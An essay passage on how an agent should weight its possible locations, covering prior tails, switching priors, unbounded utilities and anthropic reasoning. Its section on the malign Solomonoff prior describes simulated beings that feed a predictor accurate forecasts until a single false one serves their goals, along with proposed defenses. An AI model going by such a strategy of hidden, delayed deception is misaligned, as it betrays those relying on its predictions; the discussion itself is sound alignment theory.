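Gunter would keep equal treatment by comparing the density of observers instead of their number. This density is the limit of observers per unit of volume in larger and larger balls around some point. The method works in most worlds with a regular structure, but Gunter constructs one in which it doesn't. Populated and empty rings alternate around a center, each with as much area as everything inside it, so the density keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit. Dorr and Arntzenius, who do not assume countable additivity, likewise find it extremely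 difficult to say what a uniform prior would be in an infinite world. Azhar and colleagues leave the infinite case aside and expect their principle to carry over once cosmologists agree on a way to assign probabilities there.

But the infinite case justifies less inequality than complexity weights produce. An agent could divide 99% of its weight equally among the first 10^100 copies and let the rest fall off like delta. These weights are valid in both finite and infinite worlds, so the agent needn't know which kind it lives in. They give room 1 and room 10 the same probability and, by the inequality, favor T2 by a trillion to one. With these weights, an infinite world can be favored over a world with one copy by at most about 10^100 to 1, so the philosopher is still enormously confident but no longer certain.

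## How robust is the learning when the weighting is wrong?

An agent's location weights may not match the process that placed it. The agent may also move from where it started, or the stakes may be highest at the places with the least weight. Other agents who know the weights may settle at the places with the most weight. A heavy-tailed weighting limits the damage from a misjudged distribution or an unexpected move. But it makes large stakes at distant places harder to handle, and it does little to stop other agents from settling where the weight is high.

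### Locations drawn from another distribution

Suppose some process draws the agent's location from a distribution p, while the agent uses the weights π. Compared with an agent that knew p, it needs on average

Σ p(n) · log2 [p(n) / π(n)]

extra bits to specify its location. This quantity, the relative entropy, is never negative. The agent pays all of it as extra log loss if its observations eventually reveal where it is.

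The table gives the extra bits for two cases. In one, the location is equally likely to be any place from 1 to 10^6. In the other, places 1 to 9 share 99% of the probability equally, and places 10 to 10^6 share the remaining 1%.

| Weighting | Even over 1 to 10^6 | 99% below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, r = 1/2 | 499,981 | 5,002 |
| Geometric, average 10^6 | 0.7 | 16.5 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
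| Power law, α = 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Elias gamma | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Elias delta | 7.0 | 1.8 |

The steep geometric weighting does badly even when nearly all agents are near the start. For places 1 to 9 it needs 5 bits on average, the same as delta. The other 1% of agents need about 500,000 bits each, which raises the overall average to about 5,000 bits. Delta is not the best in either column, but its worst result is 7 bits.

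The number of extra bits is a better measure here than the ratio of code length to entropy. *Generalized Universal Coding of Integers* (2022) points out that no universal code stays within a constant factor of the entropy as the entropy approaches zero. If every agent is at place 1, the entropy is zero and the delta code still uses one bit, so the ratio is infinite even though the agent loses only one bit.

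Dominance caps the loss at every location, not just on average. If the agent's weight π(n) is at least c times the correct weight p(n) for every n, the agent needs at most log2 1/c extra bits. Delta's weights are everywhere at least 0.41 times the inverse-square weights and at least a quarter of the geometric weights with r = 1/2. An agent that uses delta loses at most 1.3 bits if the inverse-square weights are correct and at most 2 bits if the geometric weights are. There is no cap in the other direction. An agent that uses the inverse-square weights when delta is correct loses 12.6 bits at location 10^6 and more at locations farther out.

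Both columns of the table assume that p never increases with n, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives as the condition for the guarantees of integer codes such as Elias's. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at 10^10, 10^20, and so on up to 10^100. The entropy is only 3.3 bits, but the delta code needs 197 bits on average. Complexity weights need an average of at most 5.3 bits plus a constant, because a short program can compute each place from a number between 1 and 10. A heavy tail therefore helps when the agent is farther out than it expected, but not when the likely places follow a pattern that their numbering obscures.

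### Mixing two weightings

An agent that can't decide between two weightings can average them. The mixture

½ π₁(n) + ½ π₂(n)

is at least half of either weighting, so its code length is at most one bit more than the shorter of the two at every location. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a two-part code that first names a code from a list and then uses it. With two codes on the list, naming one takes a full bit. The mixture never does worse than that, and where the two weightings agree it costs nothing.

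Mixing gamma with the geometric weighting tuned to an average of 10^6 limits the extra loss to 1.7 bits in the first column of the table and 2.3 bits in the second, while neither does well in both columns on its own.

The shares needn't be equal, so an agent that is confident in the steep geometric weighting can give it 99% and delta 1%. Code lengths are then at most 0.015 bits longer than under the geometric weighting alone, and at most 6.6 bits longer than under delta alone. When 99% of agents are below 10, the expected extra loss falls from 5,002 bits to at most 1.9. An agent seems to have no good reason to use a light tail without giving delta a small share, at least if it only makes predictions.

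### Agents that move

A joint hypothesis (q, n) assumes that the agent reads its world from n onward without interruption. If someone moves the agent, copies its memory into a machine elsewhere, or switches it off for a while, no single n fits its whole record. In a known deterministic world, the observations may then rule out every location, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. If restarting the agent also erases its memory, a new record begins and one location is enough again.

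Randomness in the observations prevents that breakdown, but recovery can be slow. In the earlier example, the agent must decide between place 1, where it sees ones half the time, and place 1,000,000, where it sees them three quarters of the time. If it spends 10,000 steps at place 1 before someone moves it to place 1,000,000, it will have about 2,075 bits of evidence against its new location, and delta's prior adds another 27. It gains 0.19 bits per step in favor of the new location, so it needs about 11,100 steps to overcome that total. No choice of tail for the prior helps much, because nearly all of the total comes from evidence that was correct when the agent gathered it.

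The remedy is a prior over sequences of locations. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, study predictors that combine the forecasts of several experts when the best expert changes over time. One of their starting points is Fixed Share, an algorithm by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth. At every step it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and draws a new one with probability α. If the experts are locations and the agent draws new ones from its location weights, the same proof gives a bound for an agent that occupies places n₁, …, n_m in turn over t observations:

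extra loss ≤ Σ log2 1/π(n_j) + (m − 1) log2 1/α + (t − m) log2 1/(1 − α).

The agent's penalty is at most the code length of every place it visits, plus log2 1/α for each move and a small amount for each step on which it stays put. This bound holds regardless of why or when the agent moves.

The choice of α matters because the bound grows with each observation at which the agent stays put. Suppose the agent moves once in 10,000 observations. Excluding the code lengths of the two places, the bound is 14.7 bits for α = 1/10,000, 24.4 bits for α = 1/1,000, and 1,523 bits for α = 1/10.

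Koolen and de Rooij avoid having to guess α by letting the switching rate fall over time. A rate of about 1/t at step t costs roughly log2 t bits per move. It also costs an agent that never moves about log2 t bits, because the rates have an infinite sum and the prior gives zero probability to never moving again. To fix this, they take positive numbers τ(1), τ(2), … that sum to 1 and set the rate at step i to 1 − e^(−τ(i)). The agent then gives probability 1/e, or 37%, to never moving at all. For moves at times t₂, …, t_m, the switching costs at most

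1.44 + log2 1/τ(t₂) + … + log2 1/τ(t_m) bits.

The numbers τ weight the positive integers, which now stand for times instead of places, so the agent has to choose a tail again. The penalty for a move at step 10,000 is 20 bits with delta, 27 with gamma, and 10,000 with geometric weights and r = 1/2. Koolen and de Rooij suggest a weighting that falls off like 1/(t · (ln t)²), as delta does. With delta for both places and times, the agent in the example recovers from its move in about 250 steps instead of 11,100.

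The same scheme covers copying. The copy that wakes up elsewhere incurs the loss for one move, and the copy that stays loses at most the 1.44 bits.

Moves may also come in clusters. Suppose an agent has been still for a million steps and then moves ten times, eight steps apart. If the agent applies delta to the time of each move, the ten moves take 280 bits to encode. If it applies delta to the intervals between moves, they take 28 + 9 · 8 = 100 bits, plus at most 11 bits for reserving half of the weight at every stage for never moving again. Koolen and de Rooij call the interval version the run-length model. With geometric intervals, it reduces to Fixed Share, which is fast to compute but doesn't keep track of when the last move took place. Thick-tailed intervals give better worst-case guarantees, but computing time generally grows with the square of the number of observations.

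An agent can also use the fact that most physical moves are short. For experts arranged in a line, Koolen and de Rooij encode the distance of a jump instead of its destination. If an agent at place 1,000,000 moves three places, this takes 4 bits, with 3 for the distance in gamma code and 1 for the direction. Encoding the new place in delta code takes 28 bits.

The gradual-drift model uses geometric weights for the distance moved at every step. With a gradually tightening rate, its bound for a total drift of d places over t steps is (d + 2) · ln(t + 1) nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Over 10,000 steps, the bound is 93 bits for a drift of five places and 13 million bits for a single jump of a million places. Geometric weights have a light tail, so they suit an agent that can only drift. An agent that someone might pick up and carry needs distance weights with a heavy tail.

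Complexity weights can handle moves without a separate prior if the location is represented as a program, as in Hutter's theory. The program for a move reads from one place until a certain step and then from another. It is about as long as a description of the two places and the step. Switching priors give an agent a version of this that it can compute.

### Payoffs that grow with distance

A heavy tail adds at most a few bits to prediction loss. It can harm decisions more, because a payoff can grow faster than its probability shrinks. For example, if an agent at place n receives n units of utility, its expected payoff is its expected location, Σ n · π(n).

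For a power law, this sum is proportional to Σ n^(1−α), which is finite only if α is greater than 2. At α = 2.1, the expected location is 6.8. For gamma, block k has total weight 2^(−k−1) and every location in it is at least 2^k, so each block adds at least 1/2 and the sum is infinite. Delta, omega, Rissanen's prior and the complexity weights have heavier tails than gamma, so their expected locations are infinite too. With geometric weights and r = 1/2, the expected location is 2.

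In all the infinite cases, the agent makes the same bad decision to give up any finite amount for such a payoff. But the cases differ in how fast the total grows as more places are counted. The first million or so places, up to 2^20 − 1, contribute 14.5 units under gamma and about 3,400 under delta. A gamma agent has to count places as far out as 2^1,334 to justify giving up 1,000 units.

Expected payoffs can also be infinite with lighter tails if payoffs grow fast enough. If place n pays 2^n, every place adds 1 to the geometric agent's expected payoff, so the sum is infinite. If place n pays only log2 n, the gamma agent's expected payoff is finite but the delta agent's is infinite. If it pays the logarithm of log2 n, the delta agent's is finite too.

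Under complexity weights, no unbounded computable payoff grows slowly enough to have a finite expectation. For any such payoff u, a program can search for the first place where u is at least 2^j. That place has complexity at most K(j) + c, so it adds at least 2^(j − K(j) − c) to the expected payoff. Since K(j) grows only about as fast as log2 j, these contributions grow without limit.

Peter de Blanc proved a more general theorem for agents that are uncertain about their environment. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment compatible with its data. He shows that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge exactly when that function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends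 the argument to an agent that follows a policy and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If a computable test can certify arbitrarily high utilities among the futures still possible, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If arbitrarily low utilities can also be certified this way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver function. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. B(j) exceeds any given computable function of j infinitely often. For each program that prints such a record number, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with all the data so far and then delivers at least that much utility. This environment's prior probability is at least 1 over some computable function of j. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many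 environments, so the expected utility sum cannot converge.

### Bounded utility or faster decay

De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution, because it makes every expected utility finite. But remote places can still dominate a finite expected utility. Suppose place n yields n units of utility, up to a maximum of 10^100. Under gamma, the expected utility is about 250 units. Under delta, it is at least 3 × 10^97, because the places beyond 10^100 together have a weight of about 0.003. The delta agent would still give up almost anything for a slightly better outcome at those places. A weighting whose tail falls slowly therefore needs a low bound to produce sensible decisions.

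A bound on utility also doesn't ensure that an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment in which the agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. The agent can never receive more than 1, but pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. They prove that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy whenever its utility function is continuous, which means that events make arbitrarily little difference to utility if they happen late enough. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is also bounded.

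Some people object that one can't bound a preference just for convenience. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows how much they would have to give up instead. The proof doesn't assume a utility function. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each so much better than the last that one would trade any prize for a coin flip between the next prize and a poor outcome, X₀. A lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with 1/8, and so on. Suppose one then trades every possible result, including X₀, for a coin flip between X₀ and the next prize up. Each trade is an improvement, but together they leave the probabilities unchanged, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

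The contradiction arises with geometric weights, so a moderately lighter tail doesn't remove it. Commenters on the post replied that unbounded utilities are harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expected utility to converge. An agent would then refuse to consider some infinite mixtures of lotteries, including Christiano's. One version, a "leverage penalty", lowers the prior probability of any hypothesis that gives one decision enormous consequences. Christiano answered that such a penalty makes less sense for the value of whole universes, because if one person's choice could affect an astronomical number of people, a universe could also exist in which that many people lead ordinary lives.

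Faster decay keeps expected utility finite if the agent knows its world and how its payoffs grow. For example, a power law with α = 4 is enough for payoffs up to n². Faster decay does not work for an agent with de Blanc's range of hypotheses, because de Blanc's proof requires only that the prior be at least some positive computable function, which may shrink as fast as one likes. A light tail over locations also doesn't help if a different world offers the same huge payoff at place 1. The agent would have to exclude some computable worlds, which de Blanc also lists as an option. Bounding the utility seems better, since it lets the agent keep a heavy tail for prediction.

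### Intruders at simple places

Complexity weights favor round numbers and landmarks. Mark Xu's post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops Christiano's argument that other agents could discover and exploit this. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict what a person will type. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the typing. Another simulates a simpler universe in which intelligent beings have evolved. These beings work out that short programs could be reading places in their world that are simple to specify, such as cells near its starting configuration. They take control of those places and write accurate predictions of the typing there until a false prediction would serve their goals.

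Xu estimates that the program for such a world needs only about 16 bytes: a few for the rules of Conway's Game of Life, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and two to specify which cell to read and how often. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The beings' plan adds nothing to this length, because it develops as the program runs. Xu uses this point to answer the objection that a predictor that later starts making false predictions must be more complex than one that stays accurate.

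But the beings also have to choose whom to imitate, and this has a price. Say the honest hypothesis, our world and the typist's place in it, takes A bits. The beings' world and the place they control take B bits. Suppose the targets they care about have a total prior weight of 2^(−s), and they imitate each of these in proportion to its prior weight. They then imitate our typist with probability 2^(−A) / 2^(−s), and the odds in favor of the intruders are

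2^(−B) · 2^(s−A) / 2^(−A) = 2^(s−B).

The outcome depends on whether the beings save more bits by ignoring unimportant targets than it takes to specify their world and their place in it. The length A does not affect this comparison.

Xu estimates two of these savings. The beings can ignore users whose universal machine makes their world hard to describe, which leaves perhaps one in a million to one in a billion users. They can also ignore all but the one in a thousand decisions that matter. Together this gives s = 30 to 40 bits, well short of the 16 bytes (128 bits). The rest would have to come from ignoring lifeless worlds and worlds where nobody uses such a prior. Xu guesses that describing the whole situation takes about a megabyte of raw information, but admits that the reasoning behind this figure may be partly circular. If even a small part of that megabyte counts toward s, the intruders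 easily dominate the prior. Nobody has calculated s, so the argument shows that this is a real possibility but doesn't establish it.

Xu discusses several reasons why the beings might fail:

- They appear late, when the simplest places are already out of reach. Xu replies that the honest hypothesis also has to start reading late, and that large numbers can have short descriptions.
- Simulating other worlds uses resources they may want for something else. Xu thinks some worlds will have computing power to spare, and that one simulation can serve many targets.
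- Groups with opposing goals may cancel out. Xu answers that one very simple world may outweigh the rest, and that a hundred equal groups could each act with probability 1%. That would cost each of them only 6.6 bits.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so strictly speaking, beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. The objection is strong in the ideal case, where the typist's world contains decisions that no program can reproduce. It is weaker for real agents, which can only approximate the prior.

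The beings also can't know which of their places, if any, the program reads. The best they can do is occupy a set S of places, which gives them a total weight of π(S). Under delta, a place near 2^100 has weight 2^(−113), so even a trillion neighboring places have a total weight of only about 2^(−73). Under complexity weights, the single place 2^100 has weight at least 2^(−11−c). The beings therefore need to occupy many places to gain influence under smooth weights, but only a few easily described ones under complexity weights.

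This advantage of smooth weights disappears if the agent considers all programs as world models, because one of them starts its output at the beings' landmark, which makes the landmark place 1. Changing the location weights keeps intruders out only if the agent also restricts its world models.

A review published with Xu's post locates the problem in the same part of the hypothesis. An agent may find simple laws for its world but no simple explanation of why it observes that world from one particular point of view. The hypothesis that beings are simulating exactly that point of view is shorter. On this account, the danger applies to any powerful reasoner that favors simple hypotheses and states them in terms of its own observations, not only to one that uses Solomonoff's prior.

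Intruders can't push the agent's loss past the bound. If they hold 99.9% of the posterior and the honest hypothesis holds the rest, their first false prediction adds about 10 bits to the agent's loss and exposes them. But the bound limits the total number of errors, not when they occur, and one error at a critical moment may be all the intruders want. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that the number of mistakes also stays bounded for induction with limits on program length and running time. Its author suspects that malign priors are more a problem for decision theory than for prediction.

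Xu considers two possible defenses. A prior that penalizes running time would give less weight to worlds that must run for a long time before anyone in them can make predictions, although some fast programs might still contain beings who can. The agent could also choose its universal machine based on historical details that are hard to simulate. The beings could then no longer single out users whose machine favors them, which would remove 20 to 30 bits from s.

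### Charging more for each bit

Another proposed defense is to penalize complexity more heavily. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* examines a prior proportional to

2^(−L/T),

where L is the length of a program and T is a "temperature". At T = 1 this is the usual prior. At T = 1/2 each additional bit divides the weight by 4 instead of 2, and at T = 1/10 it divides it by 1,024.

The proposal assumes that a hypothesis with goals of its own consists of a faithful world model plus a short statement of the goals. If the statement takes one bit, lowering T from 1 to 1/10 reduces the odds of that hypothesis against the faithful model from 1/2 to 1/1,024. In Xu's argument, however, such hypotheses outweigh the faithful model because their descriptions are shorter, so a steeper length penalty worsens the problem it was supposed to fix. If the description is 10 bits shorter, the same change in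 T raises the odds from about 1,000 to 1 to about 10^30 to 1.

It also makes complex truths harder to learn. The table applies the penalty to delta's code lengths and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The last column shows how many observations the agent in the earlier example needs at place 1,000,000 to overcome the prior's higher weight on place 1.

| Temperature | Bits for place 1 | Bits for place 10^6 | Observations needed |
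|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 143 |
| 1/2 | 0.07 | 54 | 286 |
| 1/10 | almost 0 | 270 | 1,431 |

Rescaling lowers the penalty on the simplest location, but it can't change the difference in penalty between two locations, which grows in proportion to 1/T. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* similarly concludes that, for programs, data just sufficient to identify the right hypothesis at one temperature may be insufficient at a lower one.

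Setting T = 1/2 also weakens dominance, because complexity weights become proportional to 2^(−2K(n)). For most n with k + 1 binary digits, K(n) is about k + K(k), so the code length is about 2k + 2K(k). Gamma uses only 2k + 1 bits, and the difference grows without limit, so the steeper weights no longer dominate even gamma or the inverse-square law. They still dominate every power law with α above 2, so their code lengths remain within a constant factor of log2 n for large n.

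A subtler problem is that the weights begin to depend on how one counts programs. Suppose a program of length L ignores the bit that follows it. One can count it once, or count the versions ending in 0 and 1 as two programs of length L + 1. At T = 1 this makes no difference, because each longer version has half the original weight. At T = 1/2 each has a quarter, so together they have only half. A hypothesis that many programs express, such as a physical law with many equivalent coordinate systems, loses weight relative to one with a single short program. The constant that separates two universal machines also grows in proportion to 1/T.

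As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the shortest program that fits the data, and the agent predicts with that program alone instead of averaging. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* concludes that this would ruin the prior for its intended use, estimating the risks of plans that other systems propose. A lower temperature might make a 5% risk look negligible just because the hypotheses that predict it have longer programs.

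## Can an agent do without a prior on location?

Every weighting discussed so far depends on an arbitrary choice, such as where the numbering starts or which universal machine runs the programs. An agent that never had to weight its possible locations would avoid this problem. There are several proposals for such an agent, but most of them reintroduce location weights in another part of the theory.

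### Weights as a hypothesis to test

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, keep the weights but treat them as something to test. They consider a universe that contains N exact copies of everything we know, at different places. Even a deterministic theory with exact initial conditions leaves open which copy we are. They therefore add a "xerographic distribution" ξ (xerography is photocopying), where ξ(A) is the probability that we are copy A. The probability of seeing q next is then

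Σ ξ(A) · P(q at A).

Observation tests only the pair of theory and distribution, which Srednicki and Hartle call a framework.

Their main example is a universe with many cycles in time, each entirely red or entirely blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, and each has a 1% chance of containing an observer. Under one theory, all the cycles are red, and under the other, only 500 are. We look and see red. The chance that someone somewhere sees red is 99.996% under the first theory and 99.3% under the second, so knowing only that someone sees red hardly helps us choose between the theories. If we assume we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe, our chance of seeing red is 1 under the first theory and 1/2 under the second. Seeing red then favors the all-red theory by two to one.

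The same observation can favor one distribution over another. Suppose we know that 500 cycles are red. Equal weights on all observers give red a probability of 1/2, while equal weights on only the observers who see red give it a probability of 1. The data favor the second distribution by two to one, but Srednicki and Hartle call this trivial, because that distribution already assumes that we see red.

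This is a general problem with choosing location weights by how well they fit. If an agent learns that it is at place 1,000,000, delta weights beat an inverse-square law by about 6,000 to 1. Equal weights on the first million places beat delta by about 270 to 1, and a distribution with all its weight on place 1,000,000 beats those equal weights by a million to one. The agent needs a prior that penalizes tailor-made distributions. Srednicki and Hartle do assign a prior probability P(ξ) to each distribution, but for any given theory we can average over them:

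π(n) = Σ P(ξ) · ξ(n).

An agent that tests many distributions makes exactly the same predictions as one that uses the single weighting π. If the list includes every weighting that an algorithm can approximate from below, and each weighting ξ has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(ξ)), then π is again the complexity weighting up to a constant factor.

An agent also gets little evidence about ξ. It has only one location, so even if it learns n exactly, the evidence for ξ₁ over ξ₂ is only the ratio ξ₁(n)/ξ₂(n). As long as all the copies have the same chances of seeing each outcome, ξ does not affect the forecast and the agent learns nothing about it. Srednicki and Hartle suggest giving low weight to Boltzmann brains because the resulting framework makes firm predictions, which later observations can support. This works only if the ordinary copy and the brains see different things next.

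Sometimes the choice of weights hardly matters. Srednicki and Hartle imagine many laboratories across a vast universe measuring the same physical constant. In a few, the average result is far from the true value by chance. We assume that our laboratory is typical, predict that the next measurement will agree with the earlier ones, and check the prediction. Any weighting of the laboratories that is unrelated to their luck gives nearly the same forecast.

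### Using only the fact that someone exists

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes a rule with no distribution over locations. The agent conditions on everything it knows, including every detail of its memories, except that these memories are its own. Its evidence is therefore that someone with exactly these memories exists.

Suppose a world has N observers, and each independently has a tiny chance ε of ending up with exactly the agent's memories. The probability that at least one does is

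1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε, as long as Nε is much smaller than 1.

A world with twice as many observers therefore gets twice the weight. This matches the result of combining self-sampling and self-indication, but the agent never has to choose a reference class. Neal considers that a major advantage, because a choice of reference class reflects no belief about the world and so shouldn't affect beliefs about facts.

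This works only if the memories are detailed. In one of Neal's examples, you take part in an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, from 1 to 20, all equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject getting this sequence, 20 subjects become 7.4 times as likely as one. The ratio should be 20, because you were 20 times as likely to be recruited for the larger experiment. Three tosses don't give enough detail, since at least one of 20 subjects will probably get that sequence. Once you include the rest of your memories, ε becomes tiny and the ratio rises to 20.

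The problem with three coin tosses and 20 subjects also arises for a lifetime of memories if the universe is large enough. When N is far above 1/ε, someone with the agent's memories almost certainly exists under every theory, so the evidence no longer distinguishes between the theories. The rule also fails at prediction. If the next observation is a 0 or a 1, the universe almost certainly contains someone with these memories who then sees a 0, and someone else with them who then sees a 1. The rule therefore gives each outcome a probability near 1, and the two add up to almost 2. The All-a-Carte world would also be nearly unbeatable, as it is for an agent that rescales its weights over its own copies.

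Neal restricts the rule to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories, and warns that thought experiments pushed to extremes have produced spurious paradoxes elsewhere. If each person has 8 million bits of patternless memories, a universe can contain almost 2^4,000,000 observers before any two are likely to match by chance. The restriction matters much more for a program that someone can copy, because two copies have the same memories in a universe of any size.

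Sleeping Beauty shows how this affects a copied agent. Suppose that on each waking she notices k random bits, and she has no other way to tell the wakings apart. After heads, the chance that someone sees exactly those bits is 2^(−k). After tails there are two wakings, so the chance is 1 − (1 − 2^(−k))². Bayes' rule then gives

P(heads) = 1 / (3 − 2^(−k)).

Under full non-indexical conditioning, Sleeping Beauty's probability of heads is 1/2 before she notices anything, 2/5 after one random bit and 0.3334 after ten. Neal thinks 1/3 is right, and a person notices far more than ten random details as soon as she wakes, so her answer would be very close to that. But a program restarted in exactly the same state begins at 1/2 and moves to 2/5 after it reads one random bit, whichever value the bit has. Fixed location weights avoid this odd shift, because a fair random bit halves the weight of every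 waking.

### One program for actions and percepts

Meulemans and colleagues give each "universe", a joint description of agent and environment, a prior weight of roughly 2^(−K). The agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts. The prior has no separate term for location, but by their definitions the description of the universe already includes it.

In the multi-agent version, a world contains several agents, each with its own policy. To get the universe of agent i, one fixes all the policies and keeps only the actions and percepts of agent i. A program for this universe can simulate everyone and then print one agent's history, so

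K(universe of agent i) ≤ K(world) + K(i | world) + c,

where "world" stands for a program that includes all the policies. If the world has a thousand agents, naming agent 700 takes 16 bits in delta code. AIXI's single input stream hides the location in the same way.

Two agents in the same world thus give two hypotheses unless their histories have the same probabilities forever. If they do, the agents give a single hypothesis, whose prior weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that generate it. If their histories match so far but will diverge later, the odds between the two hypotheses remain the prior odds, which depend on how easy each agent is to describe, as they do with complexity weights.

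The main gain is in how the agent reasons about its copies. If an agent's program takes 10,000 bits and its environment contains a copy of it, one description can serve for both, which saves about 10,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such savings can be arbitrarily large, whichever universal machine defines the prior. The agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do. In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating yields an expected 3p points and defecting yields 5 − 4p, so an agent that reasons this way cooperates whenever p is above 5/7.

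Such an agent doesn't need to know which twin it is, because the game is the same for both. But its location matters if the payoffs differ by place, as in the bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. Neither copy can work out how likely it is to be the one that wins just from knowing that both will accept.

### An agent that is nowhere in particular

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, identifies an agent at a given moment with its "self state", an abstract pattern that might describe all the information in a brain. Several places in a universe may realize the same pattern, but the agent isn't one realization rather than another, so it is not at one of those places without knowing which. For Müller, the basic question is which self state comes next, and the present state alone determines the probability of each possible next state.

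Müller motivates this with the example of a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run a simulation of them. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. A doctor answers that there is a person now and there will be a computer later, and that there is nothing more to know. Müller finds it absurd that we could say nothing about an experiment someone can undergo, even if outsiders can't check the result. Counting copies doesn't give a general answer either, because someone might make infinitely many, each so slightly different from the previous one that there is no obvious point at which they stop being copies of the patient.

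In the simplest version, the bit model, self states are finite strings of bits. The state x changes to x0 or x1 with the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior gives to the next bit, rescaled to add up to 1. These are supposed to be objective chances, whether or not the agent can calculate them. After n ones in a row, the chance of a zero is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, or roughly 1/n for most n.

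Location comes back when Müller explains why we seem to live in an orderly external world. Let μ be any computable distribution over bit sequences. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances in the bit model converge to those given by μ, so the agent's experience looks as if a process with that distribution were generating it. Müller notes that both the world and the agent's place in it must then be simple, because the program for μ has to specify both. For an agent at place n of world q, this means

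K(μ) ≤ K(q) + K(n|q) + c.

This is the same sum as in Hutter's two-program theory, but here it is part of a proposed law of nature instead of a prior.

The choice of universal machine is still a difficulty. Müller counts as predictions only the results that hold for every universal machine. This avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves many questions about copies unanswered. If ten copies are about to read different room numbers, changing the machine can reverse the odds between any two of them, so the theory doesn't determine which number to expect.

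When the theory does give an answer, it can conflict with what outsiders see. Suppose you run a simulated world and place a giant pink rabbit beside the house of Charlie, an inhabitant you have been watching. On your screen, Charlie looks astonished. But you haven't changed Charlie's self state from just before the rabbit appeared, and that state makes an ordinary street far more likely to come next than a rabbit. According to Müller, Charlie will therefore probably experience the ordinary street next, while the astonished figure on the screen represents a much less likely continuation, a "probabilistic changeling".

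Nobody outside can check such a claim. The updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), replies that the theory also makes predictions everyone can check, and that their success is evidence for the private ones. This seems to me weak evidence for choosing between rules for copies, because the public predictions match those of ordinary physics.

 

A rival theory that combined ordinary physics with delta weights would pass all the same public tests but could give the patient a different answer.

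### No right answer

The philosopher Emily Adlam, who wrote *Against Self-Location*, holds that the patient's question has no rationally compelling answer. She calls credences that divide probability among places in a single world "pure" self-locating credences, and holds that any of them are permissible if they obey the laws of probability.

Everyday uncertainty about location is usually uncertainty about which possible world you are in. If you wake without a clock, you may not know whether it is six or seven, but you slept longer in the worlds where it is seven. A physical process determined when you woke, and evidence about that process can guide your credences. In a pure case, such as the copies with blue and green hair, physical processes made the copies and dyed their hair, but no further process placed you in one of the bodies. *Against Self-Location* argues that equal probabilities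 work for dice because they reflect symmetries in how dice fall, and that this justification is missing when no process selects the outcome.

The paper's practical argument uses five copies in comas, who are given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and are each fed in proportion to their number for a year. On waking, each copy bets on which number it has. If the copies care equally about everyone's winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them win. If they care about each copy in proportion to its body mass, they should all bet on 10, provided that copy outweighs the two numbered 1 combined. The choice of goal already fixes the copies' credences, so no experiment could show that either set is wrong. Adlam concludes that in practice these credences act as a "caring measure", which records how much one values each copy's winnings.

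The same is true of log loss. If an agent cares about copy i to degree c(i), and these degrees sum to 1, then the total

Σ c(i) · log2 1/π(i)

is smallest when π(i) = c(i) for every copy. Equal weights are best only for an agent that cares equally about all its copies. Adlam's argument thus changes what the weights mean, but an agent that has to make a forecast still needs them.

Elga has an argument for equal credence that doesn't rely on bets. Someone duplicates Al while he sleeps and tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Let a and d be the credences in being Al and being the duplicate, whichever way the coin lands. Now suppose that only one of them wakes, and learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says that his credence in heads should still be 10%. By Bayes' rule, this requires

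0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9d) = 0.1,

which holds only if a = d.

This is a problem for unequal location weights. With a = 0.8 and d = 0.2, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 31%. If someone repeats the experiment many times, only about 10% of those who wake will wake after heads, so the unequal weights add an average of 0.18 bits of log loss per trial. Adlam replies that only the second case has a rationally compelling answer, because its two possibilities belong to different worlds. The conditional credence from the first case therefore needn't carry over to it. But a Bayesian agent updates by carrying over such conditional credences.

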